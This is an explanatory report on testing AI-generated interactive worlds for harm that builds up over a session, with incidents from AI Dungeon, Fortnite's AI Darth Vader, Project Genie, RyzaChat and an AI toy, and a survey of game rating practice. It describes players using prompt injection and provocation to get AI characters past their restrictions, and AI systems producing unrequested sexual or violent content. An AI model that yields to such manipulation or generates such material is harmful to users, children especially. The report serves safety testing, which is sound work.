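# Testing the safety of AI-generated interactive worlds, where harm can build up over a session

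## What is a generated world, and how can harm build up inside one?

A generated world is an explorable environment that an AI model produces while someone uses it. The user types a description or supplies a picture, and a scene appears. From then on the user can walk about, look around, speak or type in changes, and the model produces whatever comes next, as video, as a 3D scene or as text. Engineers call the model underneath a world model, because it predicts how an environment changes in response to actions. (Robots use world models too, for planning. The ones that matter here generate what a user sees and hears.)

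The idea of a generated world is only a few years old. *From Masks to Worlds* (2025), a guide to the field, traces the history from a 2021 system that let the user pick an action at each step of a video, through 3D scenes with a movable camera, to models in 2024 that took directions in ordinary language. Worlds that respond in real time soon followed.

Testing a generated world for safety means estimating its content risk, which is the chance that a user meets material that is illegal, prohibited or unsuitable for their age, weighted by how severe the material is. For an image generator, testers can use a single-output test, in which they submit one prompt and judge the one output. In a generated world, the user keeps acting after the first output, and some harmful scenes appear only after particular events happen in a particular order. A trajectory test plays out a sequence of actions and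 judges the session as a whole.

Most research published as "world-model safety" is about how wrong predictions lead robots and other agents into unsafe decisions. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws on 163 works on this problem. In its opening example, a robot's model loses track of a hidden obstacle and predicts a clear path, so the robot drives on. In generated worlds, by contrast, the person at risk is the viewer or someone whose likeness appears on screen. There is less research on these risks. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, lists only a few papers on making video models safer and describes safeguards for them as far less developed than those for language models.

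### How the model makes the next frame

Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, is one example. A user types a prompt, such as a drone flight along a canyon in Iceland, and the model generates an opening view. When the user presses a key to bear left, the model combines that key press with the frames it has already produced to generate a new frame, which shows the canyon from slightly further left. The model then uses this frame, the earlier ones and the user's next key press to generate the next frame. Pressing nothing also affects what comes next. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) report in *Genie 3* that the model generates 24 frames per second at a resolution of 720p.

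One expression covers the whole cycle:

p(next frame | starting prompt, past frames, past actions)

The p stands for probability and the vertical bar means "given". The model assigns a probability to every picture that could come next, then draws one according to those probabilities. The starting prompt is the text or image that set the scene. The past frames are the pictures the model has shown so far, or as many of them as its memory can reach. The past actions are everything the user has done, up to and including the key just pressed. Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling*, write nearly the same formula with an extra term for conditions that arrive during play, such as a typed instruction or a reference image. It is simpler to count those as actions too, so an action here is anything the user does that affects what comes next, such as a step, a turn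 of the camera, a typed sentence or a line of speech.

The models take actions in different formats. The benchmark *WorldMark* (2026) needed a separate adapter for each of its ten models, because some accept captions, some camera paths and some function calls. A tester who writes a test for one world likewise has to write an adapter before running it on another.

Because the model samples each frame randomly, two users who enter the same prompt and press the same keys can see different things. Inputs that were harmless in one session may therefore lead to harmful content in another. Every frame also becomes an input to later ones, so an odd detail ten seconds into a session can affect what appears at fifty seconds.

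A session is one continuous visit by one user to one generated world, and its trajectory is the ordered record of each action and what the model generated in response. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Worlds with Versatile Interactions*, multiply the frame probabilities together to get the probability of the whole video, given what the user did. To get the probability of the whole session one has to add the user:

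p(session) = product over all steps of p(action | what has happened so far) × p(next frame | starting prompt, past frames, past actions)

The second factor comes from the developer's model. The first factor describes people, so testers have to find it out or guess it. A player model is a description of how likely real users are to choose each action in each situation.

Conventional video diffusion models, which start from random noise and clean it up into pictures, produce all the frames of a clip together from a single instruction, as Liu and colleagues explain. A developer can therefore screen the whole clip before anyone sees it and discard it if necessary. In a generated world, the next frame doesn't exist until the user acts, and the user then wants it at once. Developers can run automatic checks on inputs and outputs during the session (runtime moderation), but each check takes time.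 At 24 frames per second, a check that takes half a second lets 12 frames through. The exposure window is the time between harmful content appearing on screen and the system stopping it.

The other technical limit is Genie 3's visual memory, which reaches back about one minute. If the user leaves a temple and returns forty seconds later, the model can draw on the frames in which the temple appeared and keep the trees beside it in place. After a longer absence, the model has less information about the scene and may put something else there. Parker-Holder and Fruchter contrast this with methods that depend on an explicit 3D representation. Genie 3 stores no such map, so it doesn't determine what is behind the user until the user turns around.

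Genie 4, announced in October 2026, gives the user more ways to act and the model more ways to respond. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) lists ambient sound, human dialogue that adapts as the scene changes, and typed changes during play, such as new weather, objects or people. For complicated requests, Google's language model Gemini breaks the goal into smaller steps, monitors the scene as Genie 4 generates it, and revises the steps if the user interferes. According to Google DeepMind's product page, *Genie 4*, characters "can speak directly with you". A judge (the person or model that decides whether a frame, clip or session breaks a content policy) now has to check the audio as well as the images, because a character can say something threatening in a scene that looks harmless.

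It is not entirely clear how long a session lasts. Gangwar says Genie 4 keeps a scene consistent for two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3, while Google DeepMind's page gives around a minute of continuous interaction. AlternativeTo's *Google opens Project Genie with Genie 4 for AI Ultra users* (2026) reports that when Google opened Genie 4 to some subscribers in November 2026, it also lengthened Genie 3 sessions to three minutes and let users chain worlds together. These sessions are short, but Gao and colleagues ran their openly released model, LingBot-World 2.0, for over an hour at 60 frames per second. An hour at that rate is 216,000 frames, compared with 1,440 for a minute of Genie 3.

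### Video worlds and their neighbours

Genie and LingBot-World generate only video. Other systems, such as World Labs' Marble, generate 3D geometry that the user then moves through, and some of these tools produce scenes that developers can export to a simulation engine. Because the full scene exists before anyone enters it, a tester can move a camera through it and inspect every corner. But the tester cannot foresee what people will do there once somebody adds characters and rules.

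In *Matrix-Game 4.0* (2026), an external system keeps the state of the world and applies the rules, and the video model only draws the result. *PlayGen2* (2026) also keeps an explicit state, in 3D, on the grounds that video history alone does not reliably preserve an evolving environment. Neither was designed for content safety, but a separate state could give testers a log of who did what to whom, which is hard to recover from pixels. The log would not be enough on its own, because the video model could still draw a logged event in a far nastier way than the rules specify.

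A text adventure works the same way, except that the model generates a paragraph instead of a frame. The user types "open the cellar door" and a language model writes what is behind it. Text adventures are easy to test because a program can read and write thousands of turns. A session can last as long as the user wants to keep playing.

The last type is the conventional game with AI-driven characters. Artists and programmers create the map, the rules and most of the imagery before release, and a language model generates only what some characters say, or perhaps decide. Rating boards, which assign age ratings to games (ESRB in North America, PEGI in most of Europe, USK in Germany), can examine what was made before release, but the conversation is as open-ended as in a text adventure.

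### Five routes to harm

Harm can come from combining elements that are harmless separately. *SafeGen-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that turn a picture and an instruction into a video, includes a simple case in which the picture shows two people and the instruction is to make them hug. Neither is objectionable by itself, but the resulting video can be, presumably because the two may be real people who never embraced and would not want to be seen doing so. In a generated world, a user can combine more elements over a longer time. For example, a user might ask for a classroom full of children, then a fire alarm, then locked doors. Each request would suit a school story or an evacuation drill, but in that order and in the same room, they create a scene of trapped children.

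A world can also drift from its prompt when nobody is trying to change it. Gao and colleagues explain that the model conditions each frame on earlier generated frames, so errors accumulate until textures smear, geometry warps and the scene no longer resembles a plausible world. They write that most systems stay visually stable for seconds to a few minutes. Google DeepMind acknowledges that details in Genie 4 shift over time, more noticeably in longer sessions, after several complex edits or as the user moves around. *PlayGen2* cites tests in which recent video worlds changed when the tester returned to a place, and in which people and objects gradually changed.

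These findings are about appearance, and a smeared texture doesn't break any content policy. But it is a fairly safe inference that some drift will. For example, if a parent sets up a cartoon adventure with slapstick fights and the style gradually shifts towards photographic realism over two minutes, the same punch would then look like an assault.

Better engineering may reduce harm by this route. Gao and colleagues saw no visible decay in their hour-long session, although one session is weak evidence about generated worlds in general. The same system is also designed to depart from its starting prompt. A "director" agent, a program separate from the video model, adds props and events as the user explores, to keep the world from running out of new content. These additions may be unsuitable for the user even if they look flawless.

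Users can act out harm in a generated world, not just watch it. If a car mounts the pavement, the user may have steered it there. The frames could be identical to those of a film, so a judge who receives only the video, without the user's actions, cannot tell the difference. The range of things a user can do is widening quickly. LingBot-World 2.0, for example, supports attacking, archery, spell-casting and shooting. *VPA-Guard* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on image-to-video models, has a privacy category that already covers prompts that lead the model to follow or stalk a person. Those models produce a clip of the stalking, whereas the user of a generated world carries it out through a series of key presses.

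The model can't be used to tell the two apart. Parker-Holder and Fruchter point out that when an AI agent pursues a goal inside Genie 3, the world model has no information about the goal and simulates the future from the agent's actions alone. The same is presumably true when a human is at the keyboard.

Some content is harmful only when it accumulates. No sensible policy would forbid a fantasy town from including a thief with dark skin. But if eighteen of the next twenty thieves a user meets also have dark skin, and none of the shopkeepers do, the town reinforces a racial stereotype. A one-minute session leaves little time for this pattern to form, but it can develop over an hour-long session or sixty one-minute sessions. In the second case, a judge who reviews each session separately will miss it. A trajectory test can therefore miss accumulated harm, just as a single-output test can, unless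 the tester links sessions from the same user.

A user who takes an unusual path through a generated world can come across harmful content that testers missed. In a generated bakery, for example, nearly everyone looks at the bread, but one user goes out through the back door, climbs a wall and turns round, and the model fills the alley with hate symbols. Nothing in the prompt suggested them, and testers who stayed in the shop would not have found them. The developers of a conventional game would have built that alley in advance or left it out, whereas a video world model generates it when a user looks.

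Testers cannot try every sequence of actions. With only eight possible actions and one choice per second, a minute of play allows 8 to the power of 60 sequences, which is more than a 1 followed by 54 zeros. Testers can use a simulated player, a program (often an AI agent) that acts in place of a human, for part of the work. But a simulated player that heads for the bread like everyone else will also miss the alley, however many times it runs.

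These routes overlap. Users who act out a harm usually do so by combining harmless steps, and unusual paths tend to be long, which gives drift more time to accumulate.

### Six actions that pass one by one

Suppose a developer's policy prohibits realistic scenes in which the user stalks or intimidates someone, and a user starts a world with the prompt "a quiet residential street at dusk, seen through my own eyes, people coming home from work". The session lasts about a minute.

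| | The user's action | What the model generates | How it looks by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Walks towards a bus stop | A bus pulls away and a passenger in a red coat sets off along the pavement | An ordinary evening |
| 2 | Keeps walking and turns two corners | A side street, with the red coat some way ahead | A walk through the neighbourhood |
| 3 | Types "it gets dark and everyone else goes indoors" | Street lamps, closed doors, the red coat | Night falls |
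| 4 | Starts to run | The person in the red coat looks back and walks faster | Two people in a hurry |
| 5 | Types "the lamps go out" | A dark street, the red coat just visible | A power cut |
| 6 | Overtakes and stands in front of a house door | The person stops on the garden path, keys in hand, facing the user | Somebody comes home and finds a visitor |

A tester now runs six single-output tests, one for each row. In each test, the tester gives a fresh copy of the model the frame from just before the action, then the action itself, and passes the resulting clip to a judge. Four of the actions are only movement keys, so a text filter has no text to check. No clip contains violence, nudity, a weapon or an insult, and all six pass.

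A judge who reads the trajectory from top to bottom instead sees a user who picked out a stranger, turned where the stranger turned, emptied the street, sped up, put out the lights and blocked the door. That is stalking in the ordinary sense of the word, so the session fails. The violation lies in the relations between the rows, because the red coat is the same one each time and the user keeps getting closer to it. The order of the actions also matters. If the fourth action, speeding up, came first, before the bus had left, the user would be running to catch the bus.

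Checking more frames in the same way would not help. Even if the tester judged all of the roughly 1,440 frames and failed the session if any frame failed, the session would still pass because no frame fails.

Perhaps the single-step judge should have flagged the frightened glance in row 4. But the user could behave in exactly the same way without the person in the red coat ever looking back, and then there would be no glance to flag. A judge strict enough to flag someone for walking behind another person at night would also block joggers, ghost stories and games of hide-and-seek.

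Many accepted games ask the player to follow a character unseen, so a judge that reviews the whole session might reasonably allow this one, depending on the policy. *VPA-Guard* does not count clearly non-harmful fantasy actions as violations, and a cartoon spy trailing a cartoon villain would probably fall under that exception. The session above fails under a rule about realistic intimidation but might pass under a looser rule for adults. The judge needs the whole record to decide, and drift can make that record unreliable. If the pedestrian's coat turns brown between the fourth and fifth actions, a judge comparing frames may count two pedestrians, even though the user has been following the same person throughout.

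## What has already gone wrong in generated worlds and AI-driven games?

The street with the red coat is an invented example. Most of the incidents reported in the press are cruder, and several took only a single exchange to cause harm. The longest and best documented incident comes from a text adventure.

### AI Dungeon

In December 2019 Latitude, a startup in Utah, released AI Dungeon, which ran on a language model from OpenAI. The game gained 100,000 players that month, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021). Some soon complained that it added sexual content they hadn't requested, for example when they mounted a dragon to travel. In the early months players also posted online that it sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes. Within days of the launch, co-founder Nick Walton acknowledged the unwanted sexual content and said Latitude was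 working on filters.

The first filter was an optional safe mode, which removed suggestions containing certain words. Some players found that it improved the erotic writing, because the model used more analogies and euphemisms. In July 2020 Latitude added GPT-3, a stronger OpenAI model. OpenAI required most GPT-3 customers to run its filters for profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but exempted Latitude.

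In April 2021, a new monitoring system at OpenAI revealed that some players were typing words that led AI Dungeon to write sexual scenes involving children. Wired reports that OpenAI discovered this and asked Latitude to act at once. Latitude's account differs slightly. In AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, the company writes that it learned early that year that players were publishing such stories, and that it approached OpenAI. Players had by then been flagging a version of the problem for about a year.

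Latitude switched on a new filter in late April without telling players. It stopped one player from mentioning an "8-year-old laptop". VICE's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* reports that the filter flagged a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle just after the player used a swear word, and that in another story a mother could not hug her children goodbye. Players also posted screenshots of passages that the filter should have caught but didn't. One would expect both kinds of error from a filter that reads a few words at a time. A story may give a character's age in its opening paragraph and reach a sexual scene forty turns later without mentioning age again, so a filter has to connect the two passages to detect the problem.

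Human reviewers can make that connection, but only by reading the story. Latitude's staff read flagged stories, and if a flag looked correct, they might read the same user's other stories too. A tester looking for harm that builds up across sessions would want to do the same. Players were furious because they had thought their stories were private. They also had reason to worry about where the text might end up, since one player had already found a security flaw that exposed every story in the game. On 27 May, Latitude learned that somebody had posted about a hundred story excerpts on the forum 4chan. According to AI Dungeon's guidebook, they came from a contractor who was labelling data for OpenAI as part of an effort to detect sexual text about children.

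The filter's first version also banned players automatically, sometimes wrongly. Some lost their accounts over prohibited passages that the game had written and they had not asked for. Community members found unsafe material in the stories Latitude had used to fine-tune the model (train it further for this game). Latitude removed the material and trained a new model, but then found that OpenAI's underlying model had also learned from unsafe data, so the game kept producing such passages.

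Latitude ended manual review in August 2021. According to Techdirt, it also agreed with OpenAI that players would no longer be blocked from playing if their input triggered OpenAI's filter. Under a later design, described in AI Dungeon's guidebook, the system writes several replies to each input and delivers one that passes the filter. If none passes, the player gets a message explaining what happened. This design restricts the model's words rather than the player's, which seems fairer because the model caused some of the trouble. Doing the same in a video world would be very demanding, since the system would have to generate several continuations at once and check them all before the next frame was due.

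AI Dungeon had two problems that call for different tests. Some players wanted the prohibited scenes and got them by combining elements and acting the scenes out, perhaps in one turn and perhaps over many. To find these cases before release, testers would have needed to play the part of such users in longer scripted sessions. The dragon rider did not want such a scene. That story drifted from its premise without anyone steering it, though the cause was probably the training data rather than accumulated error. Testers could have exposed this second problem by repeating a single-output test often enough. Wired mentions a study from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in which researchers prompted five language models with text from the web and found all five capable of toxic replies.

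### Darth Vader in Fortnite

Epic Games added an AI-driven Darth Vader to its online shooter Fortnite on 16 May 2025, and players could talk to him. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash generated his answers, and the game played them in a synthetic copy of the late James Earl Jones's voice, with his family's permission.

PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader* (2025) gives a timeline of the morning's events. By 8:30, a clip was circulating in which the streamer Loserfruit swore at Vader while demanding to know what food he ate. Vader repeated the swear words to scold her for them ("such vulgarity does not become you"). Forty minutes later, another user posted a clip in which Vader said an anti-gay slur, apparently after someone asked him for British slang for cigarettes. At 11:19, Epic announced that it had fixed the swearing. GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader* quotes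 Epic as saying the fix went out within 30 minutes of the incident in the game, which is possible if Epic announced the fix well after releasing it.

Epic's staff told Game File, in *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up*, that they had written instructions and filters for the character before releasing him. Somebody who looked through the game's code found bans on sexual language, politics, child exploitation and much else. But a list of banned subjects doesn't obviously cover a character who quotes a rude word to disapprove of it, or who answers a vocabulary question correctly. PC Gamer adds that Vader also seemed to fall for an old prank in which the victim reads out an invented name that sounds obscene when spoken. The name looks harmless in writing, so a judge who checks only the text of the reply will pass it.

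The model composed the slur during play, so nobody could have found it by searching the game's files, as players once found the disabled sex scene known as Hot Coffee in *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*. Neither clip seems to have depended on a long build-up. The slur fits the first route to harm, since a question about slang and an accurate answer are each harmless until the answer is a slur spoken in a famous voice. The swearing hardly needs a route, because the player supplied the words. A single-output test, in which a tester swears at the character once and checks the reply, would have caught it. Finding the slur required a tester who would think to provoke the character in the right way, and Epic had a very large number of players doing that on launch day.

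One of Epic's safeguards applied to the whole session. If a player keeps trying to make Vader break his instructions, he leaves the player's squad and cannot be recruited again during that session. The rule counts attempts, which a filter on single replies cannot do. The player can presumably start again in the next session, though. Epic also kept the character turned off for children until a parent consented.

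Ordinary conversation produced a milder problem. A player who reported asking Vader whether he spoke Spanish was told it was "a useful tongue for smugglers and spice-traders". One contemptuous remark from a villain is arguably good writing. But if Vader spoke that way about every language except English over hundreds of conversations, the harm would accumulate, and a tester would have to compare many answers to notice it. The clip alone doesn't show whether he did.

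### Mario and Link in Project Genie

On 29 January 2026 Google opened Project Genie, a web app built on Genie 3, to adults in the United States who subscribe to its most expensive AI plan. According to *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026), the user writes a description of a place and a character, sees a still preview, changes it if necessary, and then explores the result for up to 60 seconds.

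Kotaku reports that Jay Peters, a reporter at The Verge with early access to Google's Project Genie, made playable imitations of *Super Mario 64* and *The Legend of Zelda: Breath of the Wild*, along with an odd mixture of two *Metroid Prime* games. Other users soon posted minute-long clips with Mario, Link and Sega's Shadow the Hedgehog. ScreenHub's *Google’s Project Genie AI game creation tool is already sparking copyright takedowns* concluded that the tool had no specific guardrails against copying existing games.

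Google did add at least one restriction shortly before Peters published. According to Nintendo Life's *Google's 'Project Genie' Is Basically A Massive Plagiarism Tool* (2026), Project Genie began refusing worlds based on *Super Mario 64*, citing the "interests of third-party content providers". Peters had evidently been asking about the tool by then, so the forthcoming article may have prompted the block, but the timing is the only evidence for that.

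A tester could have found most of these problems without a trajectory test, by typing in the names of a few hundred famous games, or descriptions of their heroes, and looking at the previews. One small exception came in the Zelda world, where Link opened a paraglider when Peters jumped. Peters hadn't expected this, and guessed that Genie had learned it from the many online videos in which players of that game jump and then glide. The preview wouldn't have shown the paraglider, but a short scripted session that tried each control in turn probably would have, since jumping takes one press of the space bar.

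This resembles the alley behind the bakery, where content appears only because the user does something, but jumping is about the most ordinary thing a player can do. A paraglider is harmless, but the same kind of prediction could produce harmful content. If most training videos of a crime game show drivers hitting pedestrians, the model might place people in front of a user's car when the user is only steering down a similar street.

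User complaints are harder to investigate in generated worlds than in conventional games. Google's *Get started with Project Genie* explains how users can flag a clip, and warns that a world regenerated from the same prompts can turn out differently. An investigator needs the original video, and preferably the original key presses, because the problem may not reappear in a second attempt.

The January version also lacked what Google calls promptable events, which are changes to the world that users type in during play. Users could combine elements in the opening description, but they could not add the fire alarm and then the locked doors once they were inside. Real-time editing came with Genie 4, which Rivas and Kumar announced for Project Genie on 18 November in *Genie 4 is now available* (2026). Harm from such edits has had only a few weeks to surface there.

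### A game character and a toy

In late August 2026, the Japanese company SpiralAI released RyzaChat, a phone game in which players follow a story and chat with an AI version of Ryza, the heroine of the *Atelier Ryza* games. Two days later it warned players about misuse, according to the Japanese news report 梅林 (2026), *「ライザAI」、配信開始2日で不正利用を警告 生成AIによる“偽画像”拡散も*. Players had gotten explicit, harmful or out-of-character replies from Ryza through prompt injection, which means wording a message to bypass the model's restrictions. Examples were circulating on social media. SpiralAI reminded players of the terms of service and promised to involve the authorities in serious cases, according to Zotomayor (2026), *Atelier Ryza AI Chat RPG devs issue warning against players*.

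In all of these cases, users deliberately steered a character towards material she would normally refuse. It isn't clear whether they did this with one clever message or gradually over a long chat, so it is hard to say which test would have been enough. Testers would plausibly have found some of the same replies before release if they had scripted known injection tricks, both as opening messages and late in a conversation. Warning players about the terms of service doesn't fix the weakness, so players who ignore the warning can still exploit it.

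In one recent case, outsiders found a problem by testing before any clip went viral, though the product was an AI toy rather than a generated world. NBC News journalists bought and talked to a plush cat that its maker advertised for "safe roleplay" with children as young as three. The cat described massacres and gang rape in graphic detail. Walmart, Target and Macy's then agreed to remove it from their online stores, as Tangermann (2026) reports in *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves*. The maker could have run the same conversations. But only a player model could address how often a three-year-old would bring up the genocide of the Rohingya in Myanmar, one of the cat's subjects.

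### What the press does not see

Incidents become news when they are funny, involve someone famous or are caught on video, and the Vader incident met all three conditions. If someone comes across a disturbing scene alone, closes the tab and tells nobody, it won't be reported. Provoked incidents are probably over-represented, because people who try to make a character swear tend to record the attempt. The dragon, the paraglider and the remark about Spanish came to light more or less by luck.

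Short incidents also spread more easily than long ones. A clip that starts just before the most striking moment leaves out what the player did in the previous twenty minutes, so it can make a slow build-up look like a single exchange. Few of these cases show harm building slowly, but that is weak evidence that such harm is rare. Some clips may also be fake. SpiralAI found images and videos of Ryza that it had not made but that resembled the game's own, and it suspects that people generated them with AI.

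The number of incident reports does not show how often harm occurs. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI systems, has one report under its AI Dungeon entry, though the problem involved thousands of angry messages, two leaks and a change of policy at OpenAI. The only large sample comes from the player who found the security flaw, who analysed 188,000 adventures from four days in April 2021. Of these, 31 percent, or about 58,000, contained words suggesting explicit sex. But Latitude allowed sex between consenting adults, and a word count does not show how many stories contained prohibited content or whether the player or the model introduced it.

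Operators can see more than this. OpenAI learned the scale of the AI Dungeon problem from its own monitoring. *Moderation in Real Time* (McDowell, 2026) explains that users of streamed video at Runway, a video-generation company, see the picture before the final safety check. A company that streams video can log a prohibited frame that appeared too briefly for the user to be sure of it, but reporters are unlikely to learn of such frames unless the company publishes them.

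## How do rating boards rate a game that players can steer?

Most of these problems became known after release. Rating boards try to find a game's worst content before release, and have long done so for games too big and varied to play in every possible way.

ESRB, the North American board, is a non-profit organisation that the industry's trade association founded in 1994. For a boxed game, as ESRB's *Ratings Process* explains, the publisher describes the content in writing and records it on video, and ESRB's raters watch the video. They don't play the game. (For download-only games, the developer fills in a shorter questionnaire from IARC, a coalition of rating boards.)

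### What the raters watch

The written questionnaire covers violence, sex, language, gambling and similar content, along with its context, the game's reward systems and how much control the player has. The video must show typical play, missions, cutscenes (short films between stretches of play) and the game's most extreme content. Publishers must also declare relevant "locked-out" content, which is on the disc but which players can't reach in normal play.

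Rocco Buffalino, who oversees submissions at ESRB, told Harris (2020), in *Part 6*, that raters want more than "a decapitation montage". They need to see the buildup to understand why the decapitations happen. According to Entertainment Software Association's *Safer Internet Day*, ESRB asks to see what led to each extreme situation and what happens just after it. The raters therefore judge short stretches of a trajectory. One continuous recording of the street with the red coat would meet this requirement, but six unconnected clips of it wouldn't.

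ESRB's staff compare the video with the questionnaire and put the submission on hold if the two don't match, according to Patricia Vance, the board's president, in Game Developer's *This Game Is Not Yet Rated*. At least three trained raters then watch the video, and each writes down a rating before the group discusses it. Bill Garrity, who was in charge of ratings, told Harris that raters would otherwise be tempted to go along with one another. Staff also compare the proposed rating with those of similar games. Raters have to explain their choice if they want Mature for, say, a Second World War shooter when ESRB has given such games Teen for 12 years.

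The publisher can accept the rating, change the game and resubmit it, or appeal. When Vance spoke to Game Developer, no publisher had appealed in more than 15,000 ratings.

ESRB's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives two reasons why raters don't play the games they rate. Many games last 50 hours or more, and players can approach the same situation in many different ways. According to Vance, six raters handled around 150 games in a busy month at the time of the interview. If each game lasted 50 hours and three raters had to play it, they would need 22,500 hours in total, or 3,750 each, in a month of about 730 hours. Hiring more raters could solve the time problem, but it wouldn't help much with the variety of play, because a rater who finished a game would still have seen only one route through it.

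Vance (2006), in *Testimony of ESRB President Patricia Vance*, gave Congress two further reasons. ESRB often receives games before anyone can play them from start to finish, because the rating has to be on the box at launch. If raters had to be expert players, the board would also struggle to recruit people whose judgement resembles ordinary parents'.

ESRB staff play games after release to check that the publisher disclosed everything. Garrity said they play a boxed game for about four or five hours, which is at most a tenth of a 50-hour game. ESRB has said that the games it tests include those that prompt consumer inquiries or reach a wide audience. If a publisher has left something out, ESRB can fine it up to $1 million, make it put new stickers on the boxes or recall the product, and stop rating its games.

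### Who swings the frying pan?

Film raters also consider context, but films have no player. Vance gave Game Developer the example of a cartoon character hitting another over the head with a frying pan. Game raters ask how malicious and realistic the blow is, what happens to the victim, how often it occurs and what prompted it. They also ask whether the player swings the pan or just watches a cutscene.

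Reward systems matter for a similar reason. Two driving games could contain the same footage of a car hitting a pedestrian, but one gives the player points for it and the other ends the mission. ESRB trains its raters to consider such differences but doesn't turn them into a score, so an outsider can't work out how much player control adds to a rating. In the research behind the system, parents wanted ratings to reflect a game's overall content and objective, not a count of objectionable incidents.

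The Australian Government's *Guidelines for the Classification of Computer Games 2023* (2023), in force since September 2024, are more explicit and require classifiers to consider interactivity. As a general rule, games may have a higher impact than films with similar content, because the player makes the choices and repeats them. Impact may be higher still if the player can inflict realistic injuries, attack civilians, damage a dead body or take part in sexual activity. A first-person view may also have a higher impact than a third-person view.

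Impact in turn sets the category, from "very mild" for G (general) to "high" for R 18+ (adults only). A film and a game with nearly identical images could therefore get different ratings.

Classifiers have no discretion over some rewards. An R 18+ game may include drug use, but if it rewards the player for illicit drug use, they must refuse it a classification, which in practice keeps it off sale. Below R 18+, a game may not offer nudity or sexual activity as a reward.

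The guidelines define interactivity partly by how users' actions may influence outcomes, which may then affect what they can do next. Classifiers also consider the cumulative effect of the content and the purpose and tone of a sequence. The street with the red coat could count as violent even though nobody touches anyone, because the definition of violence includes the threat of it. The player's control of the pursuit and the first-person view could both increase the impact.

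The evidence for the general rule on interactivity is weaker than the rule's wording suggests. GamesIndustry.biz's *Australian R18+ guidelines stress potential harm of interactivity* reports that when the government introduced the rule alongside the R 18+ category, a trade body objected that there was no proof that interactivity made content more harmful. The Australian Government's *Explanatory Statement* (2023) describes the current text as the 2012 guidelines plus minimum ratings for gambling-like content. It cites research for the gambling rules but none for the rule on interactivity. However, the rule is based on what the community is willing to condone as well as on harm, and many people may well object more to committing an atrocity in a game than to watching one.

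### A scene that nobody could play

The best-known failure of ESRB's process involved a sex minigame that wasn't playable in the game as sold. In September 2004, Take-Two and its subsidiary Rockstar submitted *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* for a rating. They didn't mention the minigame, which was disabled but still in the code, or unused files that could make female characters appear nude. ESRB rated the game M, for players aged 17 and over, and the PlayStation 2 version came out in October.

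The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising in the United States, describes what followed in its *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2006). PC and Xbox versions with the same hidden code went on sale on 7 June 2005. Two days later, enthusiasts posted a program called Hot Coffee that switched on the minigame for PC players. Console players eventually reached it too, using extra hardware, special software and cheat codes.

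According to Pinsent Masons' *Grand Theft Auto is not for kids*, in the ordinary game the hero's girlfriend invites him in after a date, and the player sees the house from a distance and hears suggestive sounds. With the program installed, the player controls the sex scene.

ESRB opened an investigation on 8 July and on 20 July changed the game's rating from M to AO (adults only). ESRB (2005) accepted that Rockstar had programmed the scene to be inaccessible, but objected that every disc contained the finished scene and that the program to unlock it was spreading. Retailers could put new stickers on their stock or exchange it for a version without the scene, and most chose not to sell the AO version. Take-Two estimated the cost of returns at $24.5 million, according to the FTC.

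Take-Two (2005) blamed an unauthorised modification by third parties. The FTC noted that ESRB had not published any requirement to disclose content that players could reach only by changing the code. When it re-rated the game, ESRB began requiring publishers to submit such content or remove it from the disc.

The FTC pursued the companies anyway, alleging that they had advertised the M rating without telling buyers about material that ESRB had never rated. The settlement became final in July 2006, according to BetaNews' *FTC 'Hot Coffee' Investigation Complete* (2006). It required the companies to set up a system for reviewing all the content in a game before submitting it, which suggests that a publisher might not know everything on its own discs.

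Australian law already required more. Distributors had to give the classifiers access to everything in the game, details of any contentious material and the means of reaching it, according to the country's classification office, quoted on the San Andreas affair in Refused Classification's *Classification Revoked Games*. If undisclosed contentious material turned up later, even material that players needed a code to see, the classifiers had to revoke the game's classification.

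Vance told Congress that no rating system could have discovered the scene before release. That is true of ordinary play, since no sequence of moves led to it. But the scene was already in the game's files, and the enthusiasts needed only two days with the PC version to find it, so someone with the same skills might have found it by searching the files before release.

### Gore that the sample missed

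In May 2006, ESRB raised the rating of *The Elder Scrolls IV: Oblivion*, a fantasy role-playing game, from Teen to Mature. ESRB (2006) gave two reasons. The game showed blood and gore in more detail than the raters had considered, and the PC version contained a locked-out art file that let players see female characters topless with an outside tool. Vance later told Congress that the gore was the main reason.

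This time ESRB confirmed the problem through its own monitoring and play-testing after release. Raters watched the original video again alongside the new material and rated the game Mature. Bethesda, the developer, had to put new stickers on unsold boxes and issue a patch that blocked the art file.

Bethesda didn't contest the decision, but it insisted that it had answered ESRB's questions accurately. Game Developer's *Bethesda Issues Statement On Oblivion Re-Rating* quotes the company as saying that it sent ESRB a 60-page list of explicit language, acts and scenes, and ticked the box for "frequent" violence, the strongest warning on the form. Both sides may have been right, because a rater can learn from a written list that corpses appear, and how often, without seeing how detailed a wound looks on screen.

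This case is more worrying for testers than Hot Coffee. The gore was in the normal game and the publisher had disclosed it, yet the sample still did not include the worst that a player could see.

Bethesda also argued that it couldn't control what outsiders did to its files. ESRB partly agreed, telling parents that no rating service could take player-made modifications into account (ESRB, 2006). The topless art counted toward the rating because it was on the disc. If a player had drawn it from scratch, it presumably would not have affected the rating.

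### Thousands of words and a few puffs of smoke

In the *Scribblenauts* puzzle games, players type a word and the object appears. ESRB rated the first game E10+, for ages ten and up. The rating summary, reprinted in Vooks' *Scribblenauts cops ESRB rating of 10 under entertaining circumstances*, mentions a bicycle jumping over a baby and a bulldozer clearing away a shark. The sequel let players add adjectives, and ESRB's summary for *Super Scribblenauts* lists a "flaming snowman" that can set fire to a Christmas tree, a corpse-eating "carnivorous bike" and a "homicidal house" that attacks a man.

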